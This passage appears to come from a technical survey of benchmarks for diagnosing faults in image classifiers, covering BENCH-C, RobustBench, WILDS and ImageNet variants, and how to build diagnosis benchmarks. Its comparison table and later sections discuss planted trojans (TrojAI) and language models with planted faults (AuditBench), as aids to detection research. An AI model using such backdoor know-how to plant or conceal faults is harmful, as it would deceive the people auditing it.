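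A high robustness score does not rule out other faults. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines RobustBench's ImageNet networks and concludes that a network can meet the robustness requirement while its categories differ substantially from people's.

WILDS's current standing is harder to establish. Its *Get started* page still lists ten datasets. The figure of 46 is from Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list on a website that collects published results, and may not be the true record. The method that scored 46 dates from 2022 and uses a much larger network than the original test did. A later version of the benchmark added unlabelled data, but *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports that methods using such data had only limited success.

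### BENCH-C and changes in confidence

Damage to a picture can lower a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents BENCH-C, a benchmark built to measure this effect in models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures.

They started with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and damaged the pictures in 19 ways, at five levels of severity. They then selected 849 varied questions on which three small models' answers tended to change with severity. This gives 80,655 damaged pictures, each paired with the original.

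Across the 13 models tested, damaging the picture changed 12.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by an average of only 7.2 points, although 16.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

To include changes in confidence, Sui and colleagues first define a mismatch. For a right answer, the mismatch is 1 minus the model's confidence. For a wrong answer, it is the confidence itself. Their main score is

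*robustness alignment score = −(change in mismatch) − overconfidence penalty − hesitation penalty*

The overconfidence penalty applies when the mismatch grows and the model becomes more decisive. It equals the rise in mismatch times the fall in entropy. Entropy measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. The hesitation penalty applies when the mismatch shrinks but the model becomes less decisive.

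For example, if damage lowers a model's confidence in a right answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the mismatch rises by 0.3 and the score is −0.3. If it instead raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the mismatch also rises by 0.3. But with four options and the remaining probability spread evenly, the entropy falls by about 0.38, so the score is −0.3 − 0.3 × 0.38, or about −0.41. Accuracy does not change in either case.

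BENCH-C shows which kinds of image damage affect which model, but not how often such failures happen in normal use, because its builders chose questions that were sensitive to damage. It applies only one kind of damage at a time, whereas a real photograph may be both dark and blurred. The main analysis needs the model's probability for each option, which companies often do not reveal. The researchers can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, at extra cost.

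BENCH-C reports that blur did the most harm to answers that were originally right, and suggests that the models may depend on fine details. It acknowledges that this does not prove an internal cause, so the benchmark has no established diagnosis to score another tool against.

### Why a set of hard inputs is not enough

According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, WILDS has too few labeled slices to test diagnosis tools systematically, and ImageNet-C doesn't include trained models known to fail on particular slices. If a tool reports that a network fails in fog, ImageNet-C's labels show which pictures are foggy, but evaluators still have to check whether the network does worse on them.

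RobustBench supplies networks, and its attacks provide some reliable labels. The best CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 75.28% correctly under attack, so attacks turn a right answer into a wrong one for about 18% of the pictures. A tool that declared the network robust on any of those pictures would be wrong. The labels for the 75.28% are uncertain because a better attack might succeed. RobustBench also has no fault-free network to use as a control, since every network on the list fails on some pictures.

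WILDS records which hospital each picture came from, but not why a network fails on pictures from a new hospital. The cause might be the scanner, the patients or the way the laboratory stains its samples.

### Converting a robustness benchmark

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) would be a good starting point for converting a robustness benchmark into a benchmark for diagnosis tools. It describes a tool that learns, for each class, to separate the pictures a network gets right from those it gets wrong. To test it, the researchers used ImageNet-C's code to add noise to 10% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. The tool picked out the noisy pictures more reliably than a baseline that ranked pictures by the network's confidence.

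A builder could extend this idea into a benchmark. For a sign classifier that fails in fog, the steps would be:

1. Train several networks on clear pictures only, using different random seeds. Train matched controls on the same number of pictures, some with added fog.
2. Test every network on the same signs with and without fog. Accept a faulty network only if fog lowers its accuracy by at least ε, and a control only if the drop is much smaller.
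3. Test every network on the other 14 corruptions and record any further weaknesses, so that a correct report of one does not count as a false alarm.
4. Mix foggy and clear pictures into one set for the tool, along with some pictures whose damage does not affect the network. Remove the labels that show which pictures are damaged.
5. Require a fixed number of groups or guesses. Score them with precision at k or success within g guesses, and compare the results with simple baselines.
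6. Repeat the process with other corruptions and keep some of them for the hidden test set.

The third step also checks the controls for side effects, because training on fog might change how a control handles other pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe earlier research in which training on one kind of blur did not help with others, and training on several kinds sometimes slightly lowered performance. They discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions when the aim is to rank networks, but this benchmark ranks tools.

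The share of foggy pictures in the fourth step strongly affects the score. Suppose a network classifies 92% of clear signs and 70% of foggy ones correctly. In a set of 1,000 pictures, half of them foggy, it misclassifies 40 clear signs and 150 foggy ones. A baseline that picks from these mistakes at random would have an average precision of 0.79. If only 100 of the pictures are foggy, the network misclassifies 72 clear signs and 30 foggy ones. The baseline's average precision then falls to 0.29, so a better tool can beat it by a much wider margin.

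Some WILDS datasets already have most of what a fault-diagnosis benchmark needs. For example, the wheat network trained on fields in Europe and a second continent is a good control for the one trained only on European fields, and WILDS has similar comparisons for three other datasets. But each network must be checked separately, because repeated training can give quite different results. The tumour classifier's accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

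Koh and colleagues also describe real shifts that they left out of WILDS because performance did not drop much. One involves recognising objects from a car in different locations. These shifts would make useful controls for distribution shift.

ImageNet-A would need more work to become a diagnosis benchmark. After looking at tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues described several likely faults, such as associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. But the dataset does not label which fault explains each misclassification. Annotators would have to add those labels, and the benchmark would also need ordinary pictures for comparison, such as snowy scenes that the network classifies correctly.

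### What each benchmark covers

The table lists benchmarks for diagnosis tools first, then robustness benchmarks. A network counts as a clean control only if the benchmark uses it to check for false alarms or measure the fault's effect.

| Benchmark | Fault family | Data | Models | Clean controls | Source of labels | Diagnosis job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Adversarial | Pictures, text, software files, games | 19,264 | About half | Planted | Detection |
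| SoundnessBench | Adversarial | Small artificial inputs | 26 | Ordinary inputs, with uncertain labels | Planted | Detection |
| Casper and colleagues' trojans | Adversarial, partly semantic | Photographs | 1 | None | Planted | Description |
| Domino's test cases | Semantic | Photographs, X-rays, brain recordings | 1,235 | None | Existing attributes and a measured gap | Description |
| GESD | Semantic | Photographs | 5 | None | Experts | Description |
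| AuditBench | Semantic | Text | 56 | None | Planted | Description |
| Leest and colleagues' tests | Distribution shift | Tables | At least one for each of 15 datasets | Same records without the fault | Simulated | Measuring a known fault's effect |
| DEFault-bench | Training mistakes | Text | 5,556 | Half | Injected | Detection and locating the cause |
| ImageNet-C | Distribution shift | Photographs | None supplied | Undamaged pictures | Corruption program | None |
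| ImageNet-A | Semantic and distribution shift | Photographs | None supplied | None | Correct class only | None |
| RobustBench | Adversarial and distribution shift | Photographs | More than 80 | None | Attacks and corruption program | None |
| WILDS | Semantic and distribution shift | Pictures, text, molecules, code | A default design for each dataset | Matched networks for four datasets | Recorded origin | None |
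| BENCH-C | Distribution shift | Pictures with questions | 13 tested | Undamaged pictures | Corruption program | None for outside tools |

None of these benchmarks covers all three fault families. RobustBench, ImageNet-A and WILDS each cover two, but they don't test diagnosis. Most of the benchmarks for diagnosis tools cover one family, and only DEFault-bench requires a tool to identify the cause of a fault.

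This leaves untested the important skill of telling a trojan from an ordinary robustness failure. Suppose a sign classifier starts to fail when the car maker fits a camera with warmer colours. The cause could be a trojan triggered by sepia colours or ordinary reliance on the old camera's colours, and only the trojan would be a reason to distrust the supplier. A benchmark with only trojans, or only changes of camera, cannot test this skill. It would need networks of the same design with each kind of fault, as well as clean controls.

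### Four kinds of realism

A benchmark can be realistic in its inputs, the cause of its faults, its models and the investigator's situation, but few are realistic in all four.

Robustness benchmarks often have more realistic inputs than diagnosis benchmarks. The pictures in WILDS come from working hospitals, farms and wildlife cameras, while TrojAI's builders pasted coloured shapes onto signs and the inputs in SoundnessBench are random numbers. But some diagnosis benchmarks, such as Domino's test cases and GESD, use real pictures, and some robustness benchmarks use artificial effects, such as the computer-generated fog in ImageNet-C. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that corruption benchmarks like ImageNet-C usually group corruptions by their own design rather than by how cameras form images. Koh and colleagues cite research in which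 networks that withstood artificial corruptions still failed on other datasets.

Real inputs can also be unrepresentative. ImageNet-A's 80 dragonfly pictures are about one in 1,000 of the pictures its builders downloaded, so a network's accuracy on them does not show how often it would misclassify dragonflies in practice.

The causes of faults are better known in diagnosis benchmarks than in robustness benchmarks. DEFault-bench records the exact change to each network, and TrojAI's builders know which trigger they planted, although their clean networks may contain natural trojans that nobody recorded. But planted faults are not necessarily realistic, and planting them can leave traces that natural faults lack. The failures on robustness benchmarks such as ImageNet-A and WILDS arose from ordinary training, so their causes are realistic but partly unknown.

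Robustness benchmarks are easier to keep current than diagnosis benchmarks, because anyone can run the same images through a new network. A diagnosis benchmark needs new faulty models whenever the technology changes. The transformers in DEFault-bench have at most 125 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in DINOv3. AuditBench, which includes language models with 70 billion parameters, is much closer to the systems people use.

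Diagnosis benchmarks are usually least realistic in the conditions they set for the investigator. The agent in AuditBench is told there is something to find, and the people who looked for trojans in photographs chose from eight options. About half of TrojAI's networks had trojans, which would be an extremely high rate among the models a company buys.

Robustness benchmarks do not simulate the investigation of a fault. Whoever runs ImageNet-C knows the correct label and the corruption for every picture, whereas a car maker entering a new country may have thousands of unlabelled pictures and no idea what has changed.

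### Natural failures or planted ones?

The main argument for using natural failures is that engineers need to find them. The main objection is that their labels may be wrong or incomplete, and some kinds of error matter more than others.

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of many networks has a certain fault, and a share e of its labels are wrong at random. A tool that is really right a share a of the time will appear to be right

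*a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e*

of the time. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a tool with a true accuracy of 95% will score 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% will score 78%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better tool still wins on average.

Errors that favour one kind of tool are more serious than random errors. If the builders use a clustering tool to find natural faults, they will miss faults that clustering cannot find, and similar tools will get an unfair advantage. Planted faults can also be biased, even when every label is correct, because some tools rely on traces left by the planting. A natural benchmark with a few random errors could therefore rank tools more accurately than a planted one with perfect labels.

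Planted faults are still better for measuring false alarms, because benchmark builders can make many matched networks with and without the same fault. They can also vary a fault's strength to find when a tool starts to miss it. Natural failures are most useful as a second test, after a tool has done well on planted ones.

Some designs, such as GESD, combine natural failures with a fairly complete record. GESD's record is fairly complete because Zhang and colleagues corrected the networks' other answers. It sorts the failures into three broad types: confusion between similar things, interference from the surroundings, and pictures that are hard in themselves. These types describe what the failures look like, not what caused them.

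In the comparison of wheat networks, the pictures are real and the fault comes from ordinary training, but the builders control which fields the network learns from. Adding North American pictures to the training data raises the score on the same test pictures, so the missing data must be at least part of the cause.

A benchmark builder could then narrow down the cause of the gap. If adding densely planted European fields closes much of it, density is probably part of the problem. If adding fields with different lighting does not help, lighting is probably less important. The builder could publish the gain from each change and score tools on whether they identify the changes that help most. However, each change requires new training runs, and this method cannot separate two properties that always occur together, such as a wheat variety and its planting density.
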